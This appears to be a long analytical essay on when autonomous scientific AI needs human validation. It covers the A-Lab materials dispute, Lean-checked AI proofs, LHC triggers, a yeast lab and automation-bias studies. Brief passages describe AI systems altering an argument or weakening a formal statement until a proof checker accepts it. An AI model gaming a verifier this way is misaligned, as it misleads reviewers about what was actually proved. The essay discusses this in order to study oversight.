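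Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 compounds in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They found at least one fault in 35 of the 36 that the A-Lab's researchers had classed as full successes. (The other seven were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder.) In 24 of the 36, the data gave no evidence of the predicted atomic order, and the sample was probably a known disordered compound. Eighteen fits were too poor to support any conclusion, often because they missed large peaks. In eight cases, the structure in the final fit differed from the one the database had predicted. Three of the compounds were already in the literature.

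Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that people finished by hand, illustrates the argument. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern has none. Leeman and colleagues then checked the crystal's repeat distance, which is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. A random mixture should fall between these values in proportion to its ingredients, so three parts magnesium to one part nickel gives 0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.203. The A-Lab's sample also measured 4.203, so it was almost certainly an ordinary mixed oxide of a kind that chemists had studied for years.

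Other samples failed in different ways. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks in the barium zirconium tin oxide sample with four known substances, two of which were unreacted starting ingredients. The A-Lab's scans of a magnesium vanadium copper oxide started at 10°, so they could not show the peak at 9.3° that would have revealed the predicted order. Five of the compounds reported as new were relatives of the pigment Naples yellow that chemists had already described in the mid-1980s, with the metals in random positions.

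Robert Palgrave, who led the critique with Leslie Schoop, told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist who wasn't involved, thought the A-Lab's approach deserved publication at a high level. But she said the AI had treated a different composition as a new compound because it didn't allow for metals swapping places. Until software can handle this, she said, a knowledgeable person needs to look at the data and compare it with the literature.

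When the A-Lab's automated fit was poor, researchers took over and sometimes replaced the predicted ordered structure with a disordered one that fitted better. According to Leeman and colleagues, most of those disordered structures were already in the ICSD. In those cases the better fit was evidence against the claim of novelty, but the researchers counted it as a success. They had checked whether some version of the target could explain the pattern, but not whether a known compound could.

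### Why looking for confirmation is a weak test

Leeman and colleagues call this a positive testing strategy, which means searching only for evidence that would support the hypothesis. The odds formula shows why this strategy is weak. If the new ordered compound would give a good overall fit 95% of the time, and the known disordered one would give an equally good fit 90% of the time, then a good fit multiplies the odds in favour of the new compound by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The researchers therefore learn almost nothing about which compound they have, even from a match that looks impressive.

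Suppose they then look for the extra peak that only the ordered compound should produce. If it would appear in 90% of ordered samples and 2% of disordered ones, finding it multiplies the odds that the sample is ordered by 45, and failing to find it divides them by almost 10. The peak may be so small that its absence barely changes the overall mismatch, but it carries far more information than the rest of the pattern.

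This is also why a single fit number is a poor guide. A missing peak and several slightly misshapen peaks can worsen the number by the same amount. The misshapen peaks are usually a minor problem, while the missing one may mean the whole model is wrong. Leeman and colleagues add that a small unexplained peak can be decisive for one question and irrelevant to another. If it comes from a trace of leftover ingredient, the chemist may only need to adjust the recipe.

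The A-Lab's software could have identified some alternatives to the target, because it was trained on known crystals containing the same elements. But when the target and a known crystal produce almost the same pattern, the pattern alone gives the software little basis for choosing between them.

The chemistry group faces rival explanations too. If a compound appears to block the enzyme, an impurity may be responsible, or the compound may be forming clumps that stick to any protein. Repeating the assay on the same batch would give the same result whichever explanation is true. Purifying the compound and retesting it, or testing it on an unrelated enzyme, could show that the hypothesis is wrong.

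### The correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied to the first criticisms in December 2023. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, Chemistry World reported, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair description of an engineering project, but it doesn't support a claim of new materials, which readers will judge by the usual standards whether a person or a machine did the analysis.

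In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied formally in *Author Correction*, writing that readers could misinterpret their original claims of novelty. By "novel" they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, although chemists might have encountered them before. The article's title also changed from "novel materials" to "inorganic materials".

They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed that work. They removed one of the 41 compounds because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40, they upheld 36 and classed four as inconclusive, because known compounds could produce similar patterns. This lowered the headline result from 41 of 58 targets (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%).

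The reanalysis used a much better test than the original. According to the corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the researchers checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks and, where one could, compared the fits. In all 36 cases, a satisfactory fit required including the target. However, "the target" now covers partly disordered versions with the same basic structure and overall composition, and many samples also contained prominent by-products.

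The corrected supplement lists earlier reports on the same or closely related compounds. Such reports exist for 38 of the 42 compounds that the A-Lab made or may have made, including the four inconclusive ones and the two that people finished. Only six of the 15 targets that nobody managed to make have such a report.

The A-Lab therefore succeeded mostly where chemists had already shown that a very similar compound could exist. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, since there was more reason to search the literature for the disputed successes than for the failures. But it suggests that the 63% success rate is a poor guide to how the laboratory would do with compounds that have no known relatives. The A-Lab made at most four of the 13 such compounds on this list.

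### What the evidence establishes

Leeman and colleagues showed that the 2023 data didn't support the claim of new materials, and this was effectively conceded in the correction. For some samples, they also showed that the predicted crystal wasn't present in any significant quantity. One zinc nickel antimony oxide, for example, should have had a strong peak at 17.9° if its metals were in the predicted order, but no such peak appeared. For the relatives of Naples yellow, ordered and disordered crystals give nearly identical patterns, so the critique shows only that there was no evidence of order. A different technique would be needed to determine whether those crystals were ordered.

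Their own analysis was limited because they had to reconstruct the patterns from published graphs, without the original measurements, and didn't know the instrument's settings. They say their fits aren't definitive. For many compounds, they didn't carry out a full refinement and only named known substances that might match the pattern.

The reanalysis by Szymanski and colleagues, who had the original data, is good evidence that the robots often produced a crystal with the intended basic structure using recipes generated by the software. This is an achievement for an automated laboratory. The evidence for the exact composition is weaker because X-ray patterns don't directly show which elements are present. Szymanski and colleagues estimated some compositions from the crystals' repeat distances, as Leeman and colleagues did for Mg₃NiO₄.

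Leeman and colleagues would accept three of 58 compounds as correctly made, a success rate of 5%, compared with 63% in the correction. Much of the gap comes from the definition of success. The corrected article counts a disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a failure to make the predicted compound. They argue that order affects properties such as magnetism and conductivity too strongly to treat the ordered and disordered versions as the same material.

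Some of the disagreement is about the samples themselves, particularly where Leeman and colleagues found only starting ingredients and known compounds. Refining the same patterns further probably won't settle those cases. Making fresh, purer samples and measuring their composition directly would be more useful.

Another automated chemistry project, like the A-Lab, has had trouble identifying its products. Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019), in *Author Correction*, revised a Nature paper about a robot that searched for new chemical reactions, because they had misidentified one of its compounds. The error was much smaller than the A-Lab's, but it also concerned what had been made, and a faster robot or a better ranking would not have revealed it.

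### What needs an expert, and what needs only an experiment

Some of these problems require a specialist's judgement, while others require only another measurement. The distinction matters because robots can take more measurements cheaply, but experts are scarce.

| Reason for doubt | What settles it | What would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True hypotheses are rare | A second test with unrelated errors | More accurate rankings and assays |
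| The top score includes luck | A fresh measurement | Less noise |
| The score measures a stand-in | An expert's view of the real aim, then a test closer to it | Cheaper tests of the real aim |
| Another explanation fits | An expert's list of rivals, then a test that separates them | Software that searches for rivals, and more kinds of instrument |
| The relevant knowledge isn't in the data | Someone who has it | Better records and literature searches |
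| "New" has no agreed meaning | An explicit definition that specialists accept | Very little |

Experts often contribute by choosing an experiment that a robot can then carry out. Starting the scan of the magnesium vanadium copper oxide at 9° instead of 10° might have taken a few extra seconds, but somebody first had to know that an ordered structure would produce a peak at 9.3° and that the claim depended on that peak.

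Some of this knowledge is scattered through the literature. Leeman and colleagues recognised unexplained peaks in one phosphate sample as chromium oxide, a common impurity when chemists heat compounds containing chromium. They also knew that a potassium manganese oxide resembling another sample forms when potassium permanganate decomposes above 800 °C, and that the A-Lab had heated that sample's ingredients to 1,000 °C. A program that only compares patterns wouldn't use these facts.

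Other knowledge may never have been written down. A technician may know that one furnace runs hot at the back, or that one bottle of powder has absorbed water from the air. Analysts who have looked at thousands of patterns learn which mismatches to worry about, but may find it hard to state the rule. Software can't learn such things from published papers, because authors seldom include them.

Chemists also guard against errors by using several instruments. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* describes a laboratory in which robots move between instruments, and contrasts it with most autonomous laboratories, which often judge a reaction by a single built-in technique, whereas people rarely rely on one measurement. The A-Lab's 2023 campaign relied on X-ray patterns. Measuring which elements were present would have caught some errors without an expert, although for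 a mixed powder this may give only the whole sample's average composition.

Validation can work without experts checking everything. The A-Lab ran about 21 recipes a day, and reviewing each pattern by hand would have slowed it to human speed. But it ended with only 41 claims of a new material, which a solid-state chemist could have examined before publication, starting with those whose disordered versions were already known. The intermediate readings matter less individually, although errors in them can still lead the algorithm to try the wrong recipe.

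### What better tools would change

Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement that they trained the A-Lab's refinement software on only eight X-ray patterns, all from samples of the same lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded it for reducing the mismatch number in few steps. They tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. It was then used on dozens of complicated products that together contained 33 elements. Broader training would presumably have prevented some of the worst fits.

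A better objective may matter more than further training. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes newer software from Ceder's group that looks for every plausible explanation of a pattern instead of one good fit. It starts with known crystals that contain the right elements, builds combinations by adding one crystal at a time, and refines each combination against the measured pattern. By default, it stops adding crystals when the fit improves by less than 2% or the combination contains five. It then ranks all the combinations that fit well and shows them to the user.

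Dara builds a search for rival explanations into the analysis. If researchers think they have made a single new mixed crystal, Dara can compare that explanation with a more ordinary one, a mixture of two known crystals. When both fit about equally well, researchers need an expert's judgment or a measurement from another instrument to decide between them. Fei and colleagues accept that X-ray patterns sometimes can't identify the right answer without outside knowledge of the materials.

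Dara can consider only the crystals on its list, which is filtered partly by a proxy, computed energy. By default, the software drops crystals whose computed energy is more than 100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom above the most stable alternative. The A-Lab paper put LaMnO₃ at 120 meV. At that value, Dara's filter would remove a well-known compound that the A-Lab's furnaces had repeatedly produced, and the software would have to match its peaks to other crystals. Users can supply their own list, but they would need to know that the compound was missing.

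Automated identification seems to have improved since 2023, because the software correctly identified the main materials in the A-Lab's battery campaign. Current language models could probably have found many of the earlier reports that the 2023 team missed, since most are in ordinary journals. Such a literature search takes little enough effort to run on every claimed discovery.

Self-checking software hasn't yet removed the need for specialists. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that an AI system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory still needs an expert in the loop, even though it corrects its own mistakes. The system turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. Software can take over much more of the validation in fields with reliable, easy-to-run verifiers, such as the proof checkers used in mathematics.

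Better instruments won't settle what counts as a new material. Leeman and colleagues give the example of ordinary salt in which potassium replaces some of the sodium. The proportion can take any value, and chemists in different fields may disagree about whether crystals with 10% and 20% potassium are different materials. Leeman and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a new material state exactly how it differs from known ones and provide evidence of that difference. For most of the A-Lab's compounds, the claimed difference was the order of the metals, so a good overall fit could not be sufficient evidence.

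## When can a scientific system act without human approval?

Waiting for human approval is worthwhile only if the person can catch errors before they do damage. Sometimes the person can't, as in four examples from the chemistry group's robot.

Software can check that the atoms in a proposed reaction balance faster and more reliably than a chemist can. If a lab robot picks a useless compound, the research group loses very little. If the robot can use only a few approved solvents, a millilitre at a time, a bad choice is unlikely to start a serious fire. And if a reaction overheats, the robot may have two seconds to cool it, too little time for anyone to read the warning.

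Four conditions therefore favour taking people out of individual decisions: a reliable verifier that is easy to run, small or reversible harm, fixed limits on what the system can do, and a deadline that no person can meet. The first three make it safer to act without approval, while the deadline only makes approval impossible. If the group doesn't trust the robot to cool the reaction, an approval gate won't help, and the group has to improve the controller or give up that reaction.

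A verifier also needs to be more reliable when a machine submits the work. Suppose a safety check passes one in every 1,000 bad recipes. A chemist who writes 50 bad recipes in a career will probably never get one past it. A system that submits 100,000 bad recipes will get about 100 through, and more if it learns which kinds of mistakes the check misses.

### What a check costs in different fields

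Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biology with mathematics and the search for better computer programs, where software can check a candidate at negligible cost, often immediately. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore made progress on problems open for decades. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each one settles only part of the question, so an AI system has to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback.

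In the enzyme project, if one untested compound in 50 works, a compound that passes the group's assay still has only a 16% chance of working. To be 99% sure, the group would need positive results from four different assays with unrelated errors, which would take about a month per compound if each assay takes a week. A mathematician with a formal proof can get a much firmer answer by running a proof checker once.

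Waiting for human approval also delays slow experiments relatively little. An hour's wait for a biologist adds about 0.2% to a three-week experiment, but it would severely slow a program that checks a thousand candidates a minute. People therefore have more decisions to make in biology and more time to make them. Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps reviewing hypotheses against new results and records which hypothesis led to each result.

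### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and a short list of axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. According to Lean's website, the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

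With such a verifier, an AI system can work on a proof almost entirely without people. In August 2026, Anthropic set its Claude model to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and it worked largely by itself for eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics. A wrong step wasted computing time but did no other harm.

The check does require computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes his attempt to run it. His own computer ran out of memory on Claude's 13 million lines, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Running the check still takes far less effort than having experts read the lines.

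The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was an even larger test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof written with Claude, made up of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and that within a day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified it. Nobody had yet written out the argument for human readers, and Alpöge said that he hadn't mastered it himself.

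A kernel can have bugs, so it is a good idea to use more than one checker. Lean's developers published a post-mortem on a kernel bug in August 2026. Several independently written checkers accepted the Riemann proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid one.

A more common problem is that the formal statement may not say what its author meant. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

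aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n ≥ 3

In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. This error would do little harm, because Lean would reject any proof of the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because a system can prove it and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

Even experts can leave such gaps. An early version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library depended on the value of a function at a point where mathematicians leave it undefined but Lean must assign a value. Fukui explains that the formal statement would have been trivially false if that value had been zero. Two mathematicians showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point.

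Because experts had agreed on that statement before Alpöge's proof arrived, the community only had to confirm that he had proved the same one. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, Reservoir, can help with this comparison. Given a separately written statement, a submitted proof and a list of permitted axioms, it can catch a system that has changed the question, but someone still has to check that the original statement is right.

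Readers can also misunderstand which result the computer checked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, about half of which were unverified at the time. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that the main theorem was checked.

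A written proof may contain errors even when the Lean proof is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating an argument into Lean can alter it until Lean accepts it. They conclude that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but someone who learns the method from the written proof may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

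Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics with AI, separates the questions journals ask referees, and the kernel can fully resolve only the first.

| Question | What the proof checker contributes | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is every step valid? | A complete answer | Run the check and keep the software sound |
| Is this the theorem the paper announces? | A comparison of two formal statements | Decide what the statement should be |
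| Does the result matter? | Nothing | Judge its importance |
| Can other mathematicians use it? | A reliable starting point | Work out and explain the ideas |
| Who deserves credit? | Nothing | Trace the earlier work |

### The Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof in October 2026. (The related Millennium Prize problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", which remains open.)

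OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The material consisted of a Lean proof and, according to Lausson (2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), another 1,147 pages. The committee annoyed many mathematicians by withholding everything while it checked the result.

The kernel had already checked the individual steps. In a 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the formal version with the informal one.

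Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed those too. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

Repeated kernel checks of the weaker theorem would not have exposed this problem, because the theorem's proof was valid. The A-Lab's X-ray fits had a similar weakness, since a good fit didn't rule out a known compound. In both cases, specialists had to know what else could pass the test.

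This sort of review is hard to scale. The committee took about a month over one result, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families. At that rate, a single committee would need about 31 years. Most of those theorems are probably much easier to state than the existence of Yang–Mills theory, so the real figure would be lower, but experts' time is scarcer than computing time.

The committee also had to approve material for publication, and its members came to doubt that they should have this role. They still think a short, fixed delay is valuable, because the public then receives a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they concluded that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. On 25 November they released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. This is a reasonable substitute for prior approval of a proof,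 because readers can ignore a file marked "unassessed" until someone checks it. Such a label would be a much weaker safeguard for a new toxic compound.

### Collisions that nobody has time to review

Particle physicists let machines make irreversible decisions because they have no practical alternative. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside each of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Each crossing can produce dozens of collisions. Recording every crossing would produce tens of terabytes of data a second, so a system called a trigger chooses which crossings to keep.

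In the run that began in 2022, the trigger had two stages. Custom electronics made the first selection within about 2.5 microseconds at ATLAS and 4 at CMS, and passed on roughly 100,000 crossings a second. Software then spent a fraction of a second examining each of these and kept a few thousand a second for full analysis. The experiments permanently discarded the full data on all the others, which made up more than 99.9% of crossings.

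The detector's memory sets the first deadline. Each crossing's measurements wait in a short queue while the electronics decide whether to pass them on, and a new crossing can occur every 25 nanoseconds. At ATLAS, the electronics have 2.5 microseconds to decide, during which about 100 more crossings may take place. The upgraded detectors, due to start around 2030, will allow roughly 10 microseconds and pass on up to a million crossings a second, which is still far too fast for a person to make the decisions.

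People control the trigger by writing its rules, known as the trigger menu. The menu has hundreds of entries, such as "keep any crossing with two muons above a certain momentum". (Muons are heavier relatives of electrons.) Physicists test proposed rules on simulations and old data, then argue over how much of the limited storage each one should get. For common events, they may keep only one in a thousand crossings that satisfy a rule. Staff in the control room watch the rates during a run and can change the settings if something goes wrong.

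The experiments also keep some crossings at random, regardless of the trigger's rules, to give physicists a sample of what the trigger normally discards. Physicists later audit the trigger by running recorded data through a software copy of the electronics and looking for decisions that differ from the original ones.

Another audit uses particles whose behaviour physicists know well, such as the Z boson, which sometimes decays into two muons. If one muon was enough to trigger the recording, analysts can check whether the trigger also responded to the other. Repeating this over many decays shows how often the trigger misses a muon, without counting the muons that caused the recording.

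Random samples are much better at revealing common losses than rare ones. If 3,000 random crossings contain no examples of some event, physicists can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one crossing in 1,000. But only about one collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson. A few million random crossings would probably contain none, so an audit of that size couldn't show directly whether the trigger was throwing Higgs bosons away. Physicists have to rely instead on simulations and on better-known particles with similar decays, but they don't know what to simulate for particles that nobody has predicted.

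CMS has tried to reduce this blind spot with AI. In 2024 it began using AXOL1TL, a small neural network in the first-stage electronics that learns what ordinary crossings look like and flags unusual ones. It works alongside the older rules and can't reject crossings they select, so if it performs badly, the experiment mostly wastes some storage. A network that could discard crossings would be far harder to justify, because the discarded data would include the evidence of its mistakes.

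### The Chalmers yeast laboratory

A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden studies brewer's yeast, so most mistakes do little harm. It has neither a microsecond deadline nor a near-perfect verifier. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, the university's announcement of 30 September 2026, Karin Wik describes a closed loop built around Eve, an older robot designed for drug discovery. The researchers gave the system the yeast's genome, information about its metabolism, and earlier studies. The system identifies biological questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its conclusions.

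Language models often struggle with logical structure. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) therefore constrained the models' reasoning with software that learns logical rules from data, a fixed scientific vocabulary, and limits on which experiments the laboratory could run. A database holds all the hypotheses, experiments and data, so a biologist can trace a conclusion back to the measurements behind it.

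The reported findings are that, in yeast, the amino acid glutamate strengthened the growth-slowing effect of spermine, and aminoadipate partly relieved the stress caused by formic acid. The laboratory tested its hypotheses with automated cell cultures and metabolomics, which measures the small molecules that cells use and produce.

Measuring growth is a fairly direct test of whether the yeast grows more slowly, but a weaker test of why. Metabolomics can narrow down the explanations, but a change in a molecule may be a result of the slow growth rather than its cause. If the cultures have a fault, such as uneven temperatures, the system may interpret its effects as biological and design the next experiment around them. Repeating a finding in another laboratory would help rule this out.

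People still supplied the background knowledge and built the limits into the system. Ross King, the study's senior author, says that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and ensuring ethical oversight. He and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova expect autonomous AI to augment scientists for now by taking over more of the routine cycles of hypothesis and experiment. This division of labour is close to Le Cong's, except that the yeast system also interprets its own results.

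Letting a system run experiments without human approval is fairly easy to defend when it works with yeast, since a bad experiment usually wastes a few cultures and some machine time. The same software would need much tighter limits if it worked with dangerous bacteria, even if its hypotheses were just as good.

### Does science need autonomous AI?

In *Does science need autonomous AI?* (2026), the research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini argues that science doesn't need autonomous AI, by which he means systems that design their own workflows and choose which tools to use. He thinks people debating the conditions for safe use have skipped the earlier question of whether science needs these systems at all.

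He disputes three arguments for autonomous AI. Supporters say that it will speed up discoveries that improve health, but he replies that science does this only when it is aligned with human values, which people disagree about and can't easily turn into instructions. Supporters also say that it will save money, but he answers that the estimates often omit the cost of development, environmental damage, human oversight and redoing faulty work. Finally, he doubts that it will do much for urgent problems such as climate change, where he thinks we already have enough evidence and plans to know what to do.

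Hosseini also objects to the phrase "human in the loop", because it treats people as an addition to the machine's process. He prefers "AI in the loop", where software checks and strengthens the work of human scientists.

In reply, Tiukova says there is too much information about yeast for a person to analyse, and King expects autonomous laboratories to investigate biological systems much faster than is possible today.

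The collider shows that some scientific decisions can't wait for human approval, but it doesn't refute Hosseini. Most of the trigger follows rules that physicists wrote, so it falls outside his definition of autonomous AI. It is also the kind of tool he says science needs, one for important work that people can't do alone.

The mathematical proofs are a harder case for him. Claude had enough freedom in its eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem to count as autonomous, and the result was useful and took little effort to verify. But his concern about poor output is still partly justified. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined, without using a proof checker. Somebody has to confirm those mistakes and repair what they can, and a fair estimate of the effort autonomous research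 requires should include that work.

The claim that laboratories would make discoveries faster without human approval is still largely a forecast. Proposing and running experiments ten times faster doesn't produce findings ten times faster if people then need months to work out which results are real. The Chalmers group could test its forecast by running the yeast system for one month with a biologist approving each experiment and one month without, then comparing how many findings from each month another laboratory could reproduce.

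Some evidence also supports Hosseini's alternative. Fukui submitted a 60-page proof about magic squares to a journal. The reviewer thought it was almost certainly wrong but hadn't looked for the error, and advised him to write the proof in Lean with the help of AI. When Fukui did this, he had to state one assumption separately, and he saw that his manuscript had never proved it.

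## Do human reviewers and supervisors catch the errors?

An approval gate or a stop button protects a laboratory only if the person responsible for it notices when something is wrong. Psychologists were studying how well people notice problems decades before AI systems ran experiments, and many of their findings are discouraging.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer did the routine work and a human operator took over in emergencies. Engineers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest, including handling rare and difficult failures.

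The operator also gets worse at handling those failures. Someone who only watches a plant loses the fine timing that comes from running it by hand every day, and may make a fault worse when they take over. They also know less about what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

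Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump on the chemistry group's robot slowly clogs, the software might run it longer each time, and the yields would look normal until the pump failed completely.

Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a computer makes decisions because human judgment isn't good enough. An operator who can't make the decision well has no good basis for judging whether the computer's decision is acceptable.

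Some of this applies less to laboratories, because a chemist can often leave a flask overnight and think about it, while a pilot may have only seconds to respond. The points about fading skill and impossible judgments don't depend on speed, so they carry over better.

### Two ways for oversight to fail

The "out-of-the-loop performance problem" is the difficulty people have in taking over from a system they have only been monitoring. Despite its name, it is most serious in on-the-loop designs, because these rely on a supervisor to step in. A chemist who has watched a robot run reactions smoothly for three weeks may not know what is in each flask when the robot stops, or remember how to finish the reaction by hand.

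Automation bias is most serious for in-the-loop designs, where the person's whole job is to judge a recommendation. Removing people from individual decisions avoids both problems while the system works, but someone still has to deal with failures and may have lost the skills to do so.

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine rather than scientific research. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

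| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic, since real products make far fewer mistakes and nobody's health depended on the ratings. They also compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing the benefit of correct advice.

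A smaller study avoids that last difficulty by comparing AI-assisted readers with the same readers working alone. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the lack of a warning as reassurance. A chemist who checks only the compounds the software marks as hazardous could make the same mistake.

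Human approval can lose most of its value even when people reject some of the AI's suggestions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 questions that the AI was unsure about, of which it had answered 46 correctly. With one form of assistance, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

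By the odds formula used earlier for assays, a person's acceptance multiplies the odds that a suggestion is right by 0.77 / 0.61, or about 1.26. The share of right suggestions would rise from 38% before review to about 43% among those accepted. At an approval gate with these figures, people would still approve more wrong answers than right ones.

### When people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard starting point for the wider evidence, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like a reviewer at an approval gate.

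Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large improvement, but scored 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone.

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, humans and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, the combination performed better by 0.19, but this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An approval gate is a decision task, so the 0.27 shortfall is the relevant result.

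Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show this pattern, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
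| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who knew birds could overrule the AI's worst mistakes, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews overruled it at the wrong times.

Wilson and colleagues cite these findings to argue against "humanwashing", and infer that better models may make outcomes worse. That inference goes too far, because the human-AI team judging hotel reviews still did much better than people alone, and did worse only than the AI by itself. As models improve, though, more scientific decisions will probably resemble the hotel-review task, where the AI did better without people, than the bird task.

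The same three researchers have since automated their review, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost entirely different experiments from the earlier review. Humans and AI working together outperformed humans alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier 0.23, so the shortfall hasn't clearly grown.

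Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. The new pattern is only a correlation, and the researchers checked the automated process on just 30 papers at each stage.

Both reviews set a slightly unfair standard, because the better of two noisy averages tends to be the luckier one, just as the top compound in a screen usually has an inflated score. More importantly for high-stakes work, average performance is a poor guide to how often rare disasters occur. A chemist who rejected ten good compounds and prevented one explosion would be well worth having, despite lowering the average.

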